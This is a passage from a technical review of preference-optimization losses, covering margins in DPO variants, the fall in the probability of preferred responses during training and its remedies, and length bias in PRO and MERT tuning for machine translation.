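| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.2 | 46.0 |

The average rose for all four models, though the length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.1 points for Llama and Gemma. The adaptive version also has an extra setting to tune, and its margin measures the model's confidence, which may have little to do with how strongly people preferred the response. A subtle but correct preference can get a small margin just because the model has not learned it yet.

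*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) focuses on the close pairs instead. It first trains a reward model, then reweights each pair in the DPO loss so that the policy's target lead is the reward lead $h$ times a factor $c$, which is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. For example, with $h = 0.5$ and $c = 4$, the target lead is 2. To produce this target, the loss weights a pair by 1.42 if its label matches the reward model's preference and by 0.32 if it doesn't.

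Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The method's win rate minus its loss rate was 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch. IPO was the closest baseline to a constant margin because it has the same target for every pair, and the method beat it by 65 to 68 points. But IPO also uses a squared loss, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

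In the ablation, DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45% against the original Qwen model. Reducing the weight of clear pairs raised this to between 48% and 52%, while strengthening the signal from close pairs raised it to between 80% and 83%. A cost-scaled margin does the opposite of this second change, since it requires the smallest lead on close pairs. The ablation fits better with SLiC's earlier result that a constant margin did slightly better than a scaled one.

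### What a mislabeled pair does

In translation, the cost came from a metric such as BLEU. The metric could be wrong, but it always gave the same output the same cost. Preference strength usually comes from people, who make occasional mistakes, or from a learned reward.

Suppose an annotator clicks on the wrong answer and rates it as significantly better. The table shows how hard the loss pushes the two scores apart in the wrong direction as the model learns this label. The last column uses Amini and colleagues' logarithmic offset for a pair with a small quality gap.

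| Lead of the wrongly preferred answer | No margin | Margin of 3 | Log offset, quality gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.002 |

While the model still ranks the answers correctly, the margin makes little difference because the push is already close to its maximum of 1. The margin does harm later, once the wrong answer leads by 2. By then the push without a margin has mostly faded, but a margin of 3 makes it six times as strong.

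Human ratings may limit this damage, since people probably mistake a bad answer for a much better one less often than for a slightly better one. A learned reward protects less if it also chooses the preferred response, as in the review and toxicity experiments, because the same error then produces both the wrong label and a large margin. If the garbled list of cancer remedies were paired with the human-preferred answer, the list would win by 2.5 points, a log offset of 0.9. The dataset's own two answers to that question were only 0.15 apart, an offset of −1.9. BLEU had a similar weakness in the train example, where it both favored the wrong translation and set the margin.

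Rho tested an extreme case in which 30% of the training data were clear pairs with reversed labels. The weights need a cap to handle such data, because with a reward lead of −10 and a factor of 0.5, the uncapped formula would give a reversed pair about 147 times its normal weight. In the experiment, gradients spiked by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to DPO's with it.

The paper's theory overlooks a side effect of the cap, which also applies to ordinary disagreement about clear pairs. For a reward lead of 10 and a factor $c$ of 0.5, the loss with the cap is lowest at a lead of 9.99. Rho states that the best lead is always $c$ times the reward lead, which would be 5 here. With the cap, the target for a clear pair can never fall by more than 0.69, which may be why reducing the weight of these pairs helped so little.

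Sun and colleagues reversed some preference labels at random. Their method should give many of the reversed pairs a small margin, because the model will often rank the two responses the other way. Mistral's average win rate was 2.1 points higher with their method than with SimPO on the original data, 1.4 points higher with 10% of labels reversed, and 1.6 points higher with 20% reversed. The method therefore still helped with noisy labels, but its advantage did not grow.

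### Does a variable margin beat a constant one?

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tested the components of several preference losses separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding a constant margin to DPO after tuning $\beta$ lowered the average of four AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 0.74 points, or by 0.51 points when the loss also used length normalization. Both drops are small compared with the standard errors, but the results worsened steadily as the margin grew.

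In DPO, the reference model's difference in log-probability already acts as a margin for each pair. *RainbowPO* suggests that SimPO's constant margin helps because it takes the place of the reference model, which SimPO lacks. In a further test with length normalization, replacing part of the reference model's difference with a constant raised the average win rate by 1.59 points. Constrained preference optimization, the 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, also changes this margin, but not according to ratings of preference strength.

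*RainbowPO* did not test margins that vary with preference strength. The table compares the methods that vary the margin or the target lead.

| Method | Which pairs get a larger margin or target | Constant-margin baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 reward model | Those with strong human ratings | None | More accurate on clearly different pairs |
| Axiomatic preference model | Those with a large gap in GPT-4 scores | Yes | Little difference in ranking |
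| DPO with an offset | Those with a large quality gap | SLiC-HF only | More reward for the same KL divergence |
| Uncertainty-penalized DPO (difference version) | Those with a more uncertain dispreferred response | None | No clear gain |
| Dynamic target margins | Those the model already separates well | Tuned SimPO | 2 to 6 points higher on average |
| Margin-adaptive DPO | Close pairs | IPO only | Far better than DPO and IPO |

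Only two of the comparisons between a variable and a constant margin keep the rest of the loss the same. Setting the margin by preference strength made little difference to the ranking in one, while setting it by the model's confidence brought a clear improvement in the other. Margins for preference strength repeat the formula of the old cost-scaled margin, but there is little evidence that they work better than a well-chosen constant.

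### Who cites the older losses?

Amini and colleagues cite Gimpel and Smith's 2010 paper on softmax-margin. They also cite SLiC-HF for its constant margin, but not the 2022 SLiC paper that tested both constant and cost-scaled margins. Houliston and colleagues cite both Gimpel and Smith and Amini's paper. Both groups were at ETH Zurich, and Amini and colleagues thank Alizée Pace, who later coauthored Houliston's paper, for her feedback.

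Sun and colleagues cite DPO with an offset but none of the older margin losses, and Rho cites neither. None of these four papers cites Taskar's work on max-margin training or the comparison of translation losses by Edunov and colleagues. Sergey Edunov, the first author of that comparison, also co-authored *Llama 2*, but this does not establish that the idea for its margin came from the earlier work.

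## Why can the probability of good outputs fall while the loss improves?

A margin sets how far apart a loss pushes two scores, but not how high either score is. In a language model, the scores are log-probabilities. If both fall while the gap between them grows, the loss improves even though the model becomes less likely to write either response. From 2024, several groups found that DPO lowers the probability of the preferred responses in its own training data, an effect called likelihood degradation or likelihood displacement. Translation researchers had encountered a version of it years earlier.

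### Losses that depend only on differences

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every output in a candidate set by the same amount $c$, which multiplies each probability by $e^{-c}$. In the renormalized risk, this factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$Q(y) = \frac{\big(e^{-c}p(y)\big)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\big(e^{-c}p(y')\big)^\alpha} = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}.$$

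SeqNLL gains $c$ in its first term and loses it in the second:

$$-\big[\log p(u^*) - c\big] + \log\sum_u e^{-c}p(u) = -\log p(u^*) + \log\sum_u p(u).$$

The hinge, DPO and IPO losses subtract one log-probability from another, so $c$ cancels there too. The reference model doesn't change this, because its log-probabilities are constants. Only a token-level loss on one of the outputs changes, rising by exactly $c$.

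Lowering every candidate's score equally is harmless in a linear translation system, because the decoder still chooses the same output. In a neural model, the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one, so any probability the candidates lose goes to outputs outside the set, which the loss does not cover. MERT's k-best lists also left out many possible outputs, but each new round of decoding could add some of them.

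Suppose a prompt has three possible one-word answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and people prefer "No" to "Never". Training lowers the probability of "No" from 0.65 to 0.19 and of "Never" from 0.30 to 0.01, while "Yes", which is not in the preference pair, rises from 0.05 to 0.80. The loss still improves because "No" goes from about 2 times as likely as "Never" to 19 times as likely.

| Loss | Before | After |
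|---|---|---|
| Renormalized risk, with costs of 0 and 1 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| SeqNLL | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Hinge on log-probabilities, margin of 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 25 | 9 |
| Token-level loss on "No" | 0.43 | 1.66 |

The first five losses all improve, although the model now gives the opposite answer 80% of the time.

Length normalization changes the argument but does not remove the problem. A loss on average log-probabilities stays the same when all the averages fall equally, even though longer outputs then lose more in total. If the average falls by 0.5 for a 10-token output and a 20-token output, their total log-probabilities fall by 5 and 10. An equal fall in the totals now changes the loss. If both totals fall by 10, the short output's average falls by 1 and the long output's by 0.5, so the short output drops relative to the long one.

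The max-margin loss that Edunov and colleagues tested is a partial exception, because it uses the network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. Lowering the scores of all the words in the vocabulary by the same amount doesn't change any probability, so a fall in the scores under this loss may not reflect a fall in probability.

### The human translation in the candidate set

Edunov and colleagues encountered likelihood degradation when they added the human translation to the model's own candidates. The model learned to assign low probabilities "nearly everywhere" while still scoring the human translation slightly higher than the rest. They regenerated the candidates from the current model, so the candidates got worse too. They report no measurements of the effect, and their remedy was to leave the human translation out.

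The shift argument may explain why this happened. A human translation is often much less probable under the model than the model's own candidates. Training can rank the human translation first by raising its probability or by lowering the probabilities of all the others, and a loss on differences improves equally either way.

Shen and colleagues included the human translation in every candidate set, which Edunov's group later advised against, yet their BLEU scores rose by several points. One possible reason is their exponent of 0.005, which gives all candidates almost equal weight. Suppose 100 sampled translations have an average BLEU of 0.30 and the human translation has 1. The upward push on the human translation then equals the total downward push on the samples, so the average sample is pushed down only a hundredth as hard, and the better samples are still pushed up. Edunov's group generally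 used 16 candidates, length-normalized probabilities and no such exponent. They cite Shen's paper for comparison but do not explain the different outcome.

### What happens to preferred responses

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues described the problem in DPO. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Pal's group saw the log-probability of preferred responses fall on datasets where the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits.

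Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the simplest demonstration in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and assigned each prompt one preferred and one dispreferred word. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred words, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten prompts.

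| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and other spellings of "no" |
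| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and other spellings of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call the effect benign when the probability goes to equally good outputs, such as "Yes" with a space in front instead of "Yes" without one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. In their experiments, when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning. The results were similar when they skipped the initial fine-tuning or replaced DPO with IPO.

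They then tested a realistic task, training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request they sampled two answers from the model itself and labeled refusal as better than compliance. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which were ranked using a reward model. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

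In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs of ordinary chat responses. They measured the log-probabilities of both responses and many related texts, including ChatGPT's rewordings of each response. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less probable. The rewordings of the preferred response fell in probability faster than the response itself, so the lost probability did not go to them.

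In one preference fine-tuning experiment, the lost probability went to the tokens the model already ranked highest, whether or not these formed a good answer. The log-probability of the top-ranked token, summed over every position in the preferred response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Choshen and colleagues had seen a similar concentration of probability when they trained translation models with REINFORCE.

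The effect extends beyond the training pairs to test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses. In models that process images as well as text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred response's DPO score rose briefly and then declined, with a marked drop after step 1,000. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers as evidence that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero.

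### Shared parameters and similar responses

The shift argument explains why the loss allows this fall, but not why training causes it. If a model could set each word's raw score separately, a DPO step on a one-word pair would raise the preferred word's score, lower the dispreferred word's score by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged, so the preferred word's probability would always rise. Real models compute all their scores from the same parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of one response usually affects the probabilities of others.

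Yuan and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $a$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $b$ that of the dispreferred one. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $a - b$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{preferred: } \lVert a\rVert^2 - a\cdot b, \qquad \text{dispreferred: } a\cdot b - \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, the gap between those log-probabilities changes by $\lVert a-b\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response's log-probability falls whenever $a\cdot b$ is larger than $\lVert a\rVert^2$. For example, if $\lVert a\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert b\rVert^2 = 9$ and $a\cdot b = 5$, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the dispreferred one's by 4, so the gap grows by 3. If the lengths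 were swapped, both would rise, which is a problem if the dispreferred response is unsafe. In practice, the dispreferred response often had the larger gradient, so both fell.

The inner product is large when the responses share many words. Suppose the preferred answer is "Positive sentiment" and the dispreferred one is "Negative sentiment". DPO pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". Both pushes act on nearly the same parameters because the two contexts are so similar. The strength of each push is one minus the word's current probability. If that probability is 0.95 after "Positive" and 0.90 after "Negative", the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.10, so "sentiment" becomes less likely in both places.

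Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 using tweets labelled by mood. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer became more probable. It became less probable when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the two mood words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

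Their one-word result conflicts with that of Razin and colleagues, who saw the preferred word's probability fall in every run. The theory behind the GPT-2 test assumes that only the model's last layer changes. If the layers below change as well, the preferred word's probability can fall even in a one-word pair. A model scores each word by the inner product of the word's vector with a hidden vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the hidden vector along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred words' vectors, and this difference may point toward a third word.

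In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", suppose the words have the vectors (2, 1), (3, 0) and (−2, 1), where the first number measures how negative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negativity. Moving the hidden vector by this amount changes the three scores by −1, −3 and +3, which turns the example's starting probabilities into the final ones. The move raises "No" relative to "Never", but it raises "Yes" much more.

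For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred and dispreferred responses,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition on gradients, but computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data. They sorted the pairs in two preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, without exception. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred responses became more probable. Edit distance, which Pal's group had proposed, did not predict the falls. The relevant similarity is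 therefore in the model's internal representation, which need not match similarity in wording.

The score also depends on response length. Hidden vectors for different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so pairs with a longer dispreferred response tend to score high. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version to filter data.

### Negative updates on unlikely text

Ren and Sutherland offer a different explanation, the squeezing effect. They start with training that lowers the probability of one output without singling out another to raise. In the simplest model, a step of size 1 lowers that output's raw score by one minus its probability and raises each other output's score by that other output's probability. The table compares a step that lowers an unlikely output, D, with a step that lowers the most likely one, A.

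| Output | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The step against D could lower D's probability by at most one percentage point, but it raised A's by ten, and most of that came from B and C. If B is the good answer, the step against a bad answer, D, has made B less likely. A step against A raises the probability of every other output.

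DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. Where the preceding text is the same in both responses, this push cancels the squeezing and leaves the harmless update described above. The squeezing therefore occurs only after the responses diverge, which covers most tokens in a pair of long answers. It should be strongest when people or other models wrote the responses, because the trained model may assign such text low probability. In vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones.

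To test the explanation, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, so that the dispreferred ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. As expected, other responses then lost probability more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model won 47% of comparisons with the usual version before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% before and 60% after.

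Unlikely text can't be the whole cause, because in the refusal experiment the model had generated both answers itself and still lost most of its tendency to refuse. Squeezing also doesn't explain the one-word tests. The preferred word was the most likely one at the start, so squeezing should have raised its probability.

The logistic loss may also contribute, because it has no finite minimum when every pair has a fixed label. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's scores grow without limit and even preferred responses end up with almost no probability. This could make the damage worse, but it is not a necessary cause either, because IPO has a finite target for the gap between preferred and rejected responses, and the one-word tests still went wrong with it.

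The evidence is strongest for the shared-parameters explanation, which also underlies the other two. Because parameters are shared, an update to one response can change the probability of another when the responses are similar or the text is unlikely. Probability also falls unevenly within a response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, so describing it as an equal shift of whole sequences is a simplification.

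### When a fall is harmless

Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, and users rarely need the model to reproduce it word for word. If probability moves from one good wording to another, the drop in the first does no harm. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved chat models on general instructions, which suggests that such drops are usually harmless in that setting.

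The probability of the preferred response should sometimes fall, because a response can be better than the one it was paired with and still be worse than most of what the model could write. The best policy under the RLHF objective changes a response's log-probability by $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. This is negative whenever the reward is below $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might write. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 1, the dispreferred one has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 20%. Other responses, all with a reward of 2, make up the remaining 60%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy lowers the probability of the preferred response to about 11% and that of the dispreferred one to 4%, and raises the total for the others to 86%.

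A fall in the probability of good outputs is harmful when good outputs are rare. A math problem has few correct answers, so probability taken from a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO worsened mathematics and reasoning, and connects this to likelihood degradation. Yuan and colleagues add that the fall is also harmful when the preferred responses come from human experts or a stronger model, because the aim is then to make the trained model write more like them.

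### Adding a token-level loss

A token-level loss rises by exactly $c$ when the log-probabilities fall by $c$, so adding it to a loss that depends only on differences between log-probabilities penalizes the fall. Edunov and colleagues compared several ways of combining their token-level loss with the risk, using five candidates per sentence.

| Training | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token-level loss only | 32.21 |
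| Risk only | 32.45 |
| Random choice of loss for each sentence | 32.61 |
| Constrained combination | 32.79 |
| Weighted sum | 32.85 |

The weighted sum gave the token-level loss a weight of 0.3 and the risk 0.7. It improved on token-level training by more than twice as much as the risk alone did. In headline writing, the weighted sum also scored higher on all three versions of ROUGE, though by less than 0.1 point on one of them. Because these experiments measured quality rather than probability, they do not prove that the token-level loss helped by preventing likelihood degradation. SLiC's regularizers, which served a similar purpose in summarization, also improved results modestly.

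The constrained combination uses the risk only for sentences where the human translation is at least as probable as it was under a fixed baseline model. For the others, it switches to the token-level loss. Pal's group proposed a similar rule for preferences, DPO-Positive. In the form given by Yuan and colleagues, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big] - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\Delta(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

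The last term is zero unless the preferred response is less probable than under the reference model. Suppose its log-probability has fallen by 2 and that of the dispreferred response by 12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.31. With $\lambda = 1$, the DPO-Positive loss has risen from 0.69 to 1.31. Both rules use a frozen model to set a floor for the probability of good text. Below the floor, Edunov's rule changes the loss, while Pal's adds a penalty.

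### Contrastive preference optimization

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues brought the weighted sum back to translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). They trained ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter language model, to translate between English and five other languages. For each source sentence, they had translations by a human, GPT-4 and ALMA, and scored all three with two neural metrics that need no reference translation. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring became the dispreferred one, even if it was also quite good. For most language pairs, the human translation scored highest at most about a quarter of the time.

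Their loss drops the reference model and adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred translation:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The first term is the logistic loss on plain log-probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, it pushes on either translation with strength at most 0.1, while the second term pushes the preferred translation up with strength 1. In this formula, the upward push on the preferred translation is therefore always at least 11 times the downward push on the other. The preferred translation's probability would fall only if the inner product of the two translations' log-probability gradients were more than 11 times the squared length of the preferred translation's gradient.

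The table shows average scores on KIWI-XXL, one of the two metrics that had selected the pairs.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| Token-level loss on the preferred translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 85.74 | 82.43 |

DPO alone lowered the scores slightly, and token-level training alone helped only for translation into English. When Xu and colleagues added the likelihood term to ordinary DPO, its results also improved notably. Human ratings improved along with the metrics. Bilingual raters, who did not know which system had produced which translation, scored 400 Chinese-to-English examples from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 for the starting model to 5.16 after training.

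In another test, damaged copies of the preferred translations, made by deleting some words and swapping others, replaced the dispreferred translations. The KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. The drop is consistent with both explanations of likelihood degradation, because the copies share most of their words with the preferred translations and are also unlikely text. But the copies are also less informative, because a good translation model rarely makes such mistakes, and this could explain the drop too.

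Yuan and colleagues provided the missing probability measurements by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the Reddit summarization data with ten preference losses. Contrastive preference optimization, DPO-Positive and SLiC-HF all have a term that favors the preferred response, and the log-probability of that response rose consistently with all three. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. With SimPO and a length-normalized version of IPO, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses, which is consistent with the shift argument.

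Razin and colleagues list other methods from 2024 that use the same kind of likelihood term, including a recipe by Pang and colleagues and one called RPO.

### Filtering the pairs

A likelihood term leaves the troublesome pairs in the data. Razin and colleagues instead removed them, keeping only the 5% of the refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The discarded pairs tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on the rest raised the refusal rate. Adding a likelihood term to the loss on the full dataset also kept the rate from falling, but raised it by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, and beyond that refusals fell again. The drawback is that at least 85% of the data goes unused.

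PRO also filtered its pairs, but by their difference in quality, whereas CHES compares the model's representations of the two texts. Two refusals of different quality could pass PRO's filter and still have a high CHES score.

Newer remedies change the balance between the two pushes. Yuan and colleagues suggest weighting the two responses' gradients so that the gradients have the same length. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, this multiplies the preferred response's gradient by 1.5. The preferred response would then rise by 1 instead of falling by 1, and the dispreferred response would fall by 1.5. *ACPO* applies most of the change to the dispreferred response, which kept the preferred response's score comparatively steady. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* uses a regularizer that acts on low-probability tokens. When added to DPO, it kept the preferred responses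 about as probable as before.

### Do the new remedies cite the old ones?

BRIO credits its added token-level loss to Edunov and colleagues, who had credited the weighted sum of token-level and sequence-level losses to Google's 2016 translation system.

Contrastive preference optimization has the same structure and application, but Xu and colleagues do not cite Edunov, Shen or Och. They credit their likelihood term to a 2023 paper by Hejna and colleagues on learning from human feedback, and derive it from an upper limit on the KL divergence between the preferred data and the model. Ren and Sutherland cite Choshen's study of reinforcement learning for translation, but not the paper in which Edunov's group reported falling probabilities.

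## Why do these losses change the length of outputs?

Sequence-level training often unintentionally changes the length of a model's outputs. PRO produced translations that were slightly too short, while DPO tends to make chat models write much longer answers. There are three possible causes. The metric or person judging the outputs may favor a certain length, the better outputs in the training pairs may be longer or shorter than the worse ones, or the model's score may depend on length.

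### PRO's short translations

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, measured output length in Arabic-English systems. They divided the total length of the translations by that of the references, so the ideal ratio is 1. On the tuning sets, PRO's ratio was 0.981 for news and web text, and 0.958 and 0.952 for two sets of recorded talks. The ratios for MERT and MIRA were all within 0.006 of 1.

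Part of the problem was BLEU+1, the smoothed sentence-level BLEU that PRO used to compare candidates. For each n-gram length, it adds one to both the number of matches and the total. This treats the reference translation as if it had one more matching word, but the brevity penalty still uses the reference's original length. Suppose the reference has ten words, and a ten-word output matches five of them and two pairs of adjacent words, but nothing longer. Its BLEU+1 is 0.2183. Deleting a wrong word from the end raises the score to 0.2188, because the gain in precision slightly outweighs the brevity penalty. If the brevity penalty also counts the extra reference word, the same deletion lowers the score from 0.198 to 0.196.

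Scoring each sentence separately also favored short translations. Suppose two reference translations have ten words each, and the outputs have eight and twelve. Corpus-level BLEU applies no brevity penalty, because the outputs and references both total 20 words. Sentence-level BLEU multiplies the first output's score by 0.78 but gives the second no bonus, so a long translation cannot make up for a short one. When PRO scored each sentence together with the counts from other recent translations, as MIRA does, the length ratio was 1.000 on all three tuning sets.

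The evidence that PRO's own procedure shortens translations was weaker. PRO keeps the pairs with the largest differences in BLEU+1. These pairs often contain a very long, bad candidate, so they could teach the classifier that shorter is better. Choosing pairs at random, with no minimum difference, raised the length ratio from 0.958 to 0.967 on one set of talks but left it at 0.981 on the news set. In the reverse test, MIRA with BLEU+1 also produced short translations, but not as short as PRO's. BLEU+1 therefore explains much of the bias, and PRO's procedure may explain the rest.

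The table shows length ratios on the tuning sets and BLEU on the test sets. In the last two columns, the tuning and test talks are swapped.

| Method | News, ratio | News, BLEU | Talks, ratio | Talks, BLEU | Swapped, ratio | Swapped, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | 0.981 | 48.45 | 0.958 | 26.34 | 0.952 | 26.45 |
| PRO, smoothed brevity penalty | 0.988 | 48.65 | 0.987 | 26.38 | 0.991 | 27.10 |
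| PRO, length bonus and rescaling | 0.993 | 48.82 | 1.030 | 25.43 | 1.037 | 26.09 |
| PRO, corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 48.59 | 1.000 | 26.20 | 1.000 | 26.74 |
| MIRA, BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 48.18 | 0.983 | 25.81 | 0.974 | 26.75 |
| MERT | 0.997 | 48.48 | 1.005 | 25.84 | 1.003 | 26.88 |

Smoothing the brevity penalty gave the largest gain on the swapped talks, 0.65 BLEU. The largest gain on news, 0.37, came from letting the brevity penalty rise above 1 for long outputs and adjusting the target length after each round. On the talks, the same change made translations too long and lowered BLEU by up to 0.92. Nakov and colleagues advised trying several fixes and keeping the one whose length ratio on the tuning set is closest to 1. Correct length did not guarantee better BLEU. On the unswapped talks, no fix gained more than 0.14, and ordinary PRO beat MERT despite its short translations.

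### Long candidates that took over training

*A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013) found that tuning with PRO on the longest half of a tuning set gave a test BLEU of 44.70, compared with 47.80 after tuning on all the sentences. Longer sentences should have reduced the bias, because adding one to a count matters less when the count is large. Tuning with MERT or MIRA did not cause a similar drop. The following table shows what happened to PRO's training pairs.

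| Round | Words in the better candidate | Words in the worse candidate | BLEU+1 of the worse candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the better candidates were slightly longer, so PRO learned to favor length and overshot. The decoder then produced very long strings of unrelated phrases, which Nakov and colleagues called monsters. PRO merges its k-best lists, which normally protects a system from repeating old mistakes, but here merging kept the monsters in the candidate sets and prevented PRO from recovering. PRO also keeps the pairs with the largest quality differences, so it kept choosing the monsters. They were so bad that the classifier learned almost nothing about good translations from ranking them last.

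This failure came from PRO's choice of pairs. MIRA still scored 47.59 with BLEU+1, while PRO fell to 21.35 with MIRA's metric. Correcting the smoothing raised PRO's score only to 45.71. Rejecting pairs whose lengths differed by more than ten words raised it to 47.99, and choosing pairs at random worked almost as well.

### MERT learns verbosity, PRO learns length

The tuning data also affected length in less extreme cases. In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) tuned systems on short, medium and long sentences, using MERT and a version of PRO protected against monsters. They measured verbosity as the number of translated words per source word. The verbosity of MERT's output correlated at 0.98 with that of the tuning set's reference translations, compared with only 0.44 for PRO. PRO's length ratio instead correlated with the length of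 the source sentences, at 0.67. Its translations were slightly too short after tuning on short sentences and became longer as the tuning sentences did, as the smoothing explanation predicts.

MERT's accuracy is a drawback when the test set's translators write more concisely than the tuning set's, because MERT still reproduces the tuning set's verbosity. PRO is sensitive to the length of the tuning sentences, so choosing them by length offers a way to control the length of its output. In *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, Nakov and Vogel (2017) tuned PRO on the shortest half, the longest half and all of a set with one reference translation per sentence. On the test set, the length ratio was 0.894 with the shortest half, 0.934 with the full set and 0.969 with the longest half. BLEU rose in the same order, from 27.44 to 28.88 to 29.51. Weights other than the word penalty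 also changed. The system relied more on word-by-word translation probabilities and allowed more reordering, so the gain in BLEU may not come from length alone.

### Why the most probable translation can be empty

A neural translation model has no word penalty to tune. It scores a translation by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each added token lowers the score. If each of the 20 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 0.6, the translation's log-probability is −10.2. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.0001 at the first position, the empty translation's log-probability is −9.2. Random sampling would produce an empty translation only about once in 10,000 attempts, but the empty translation is still more probable than this particular good one.

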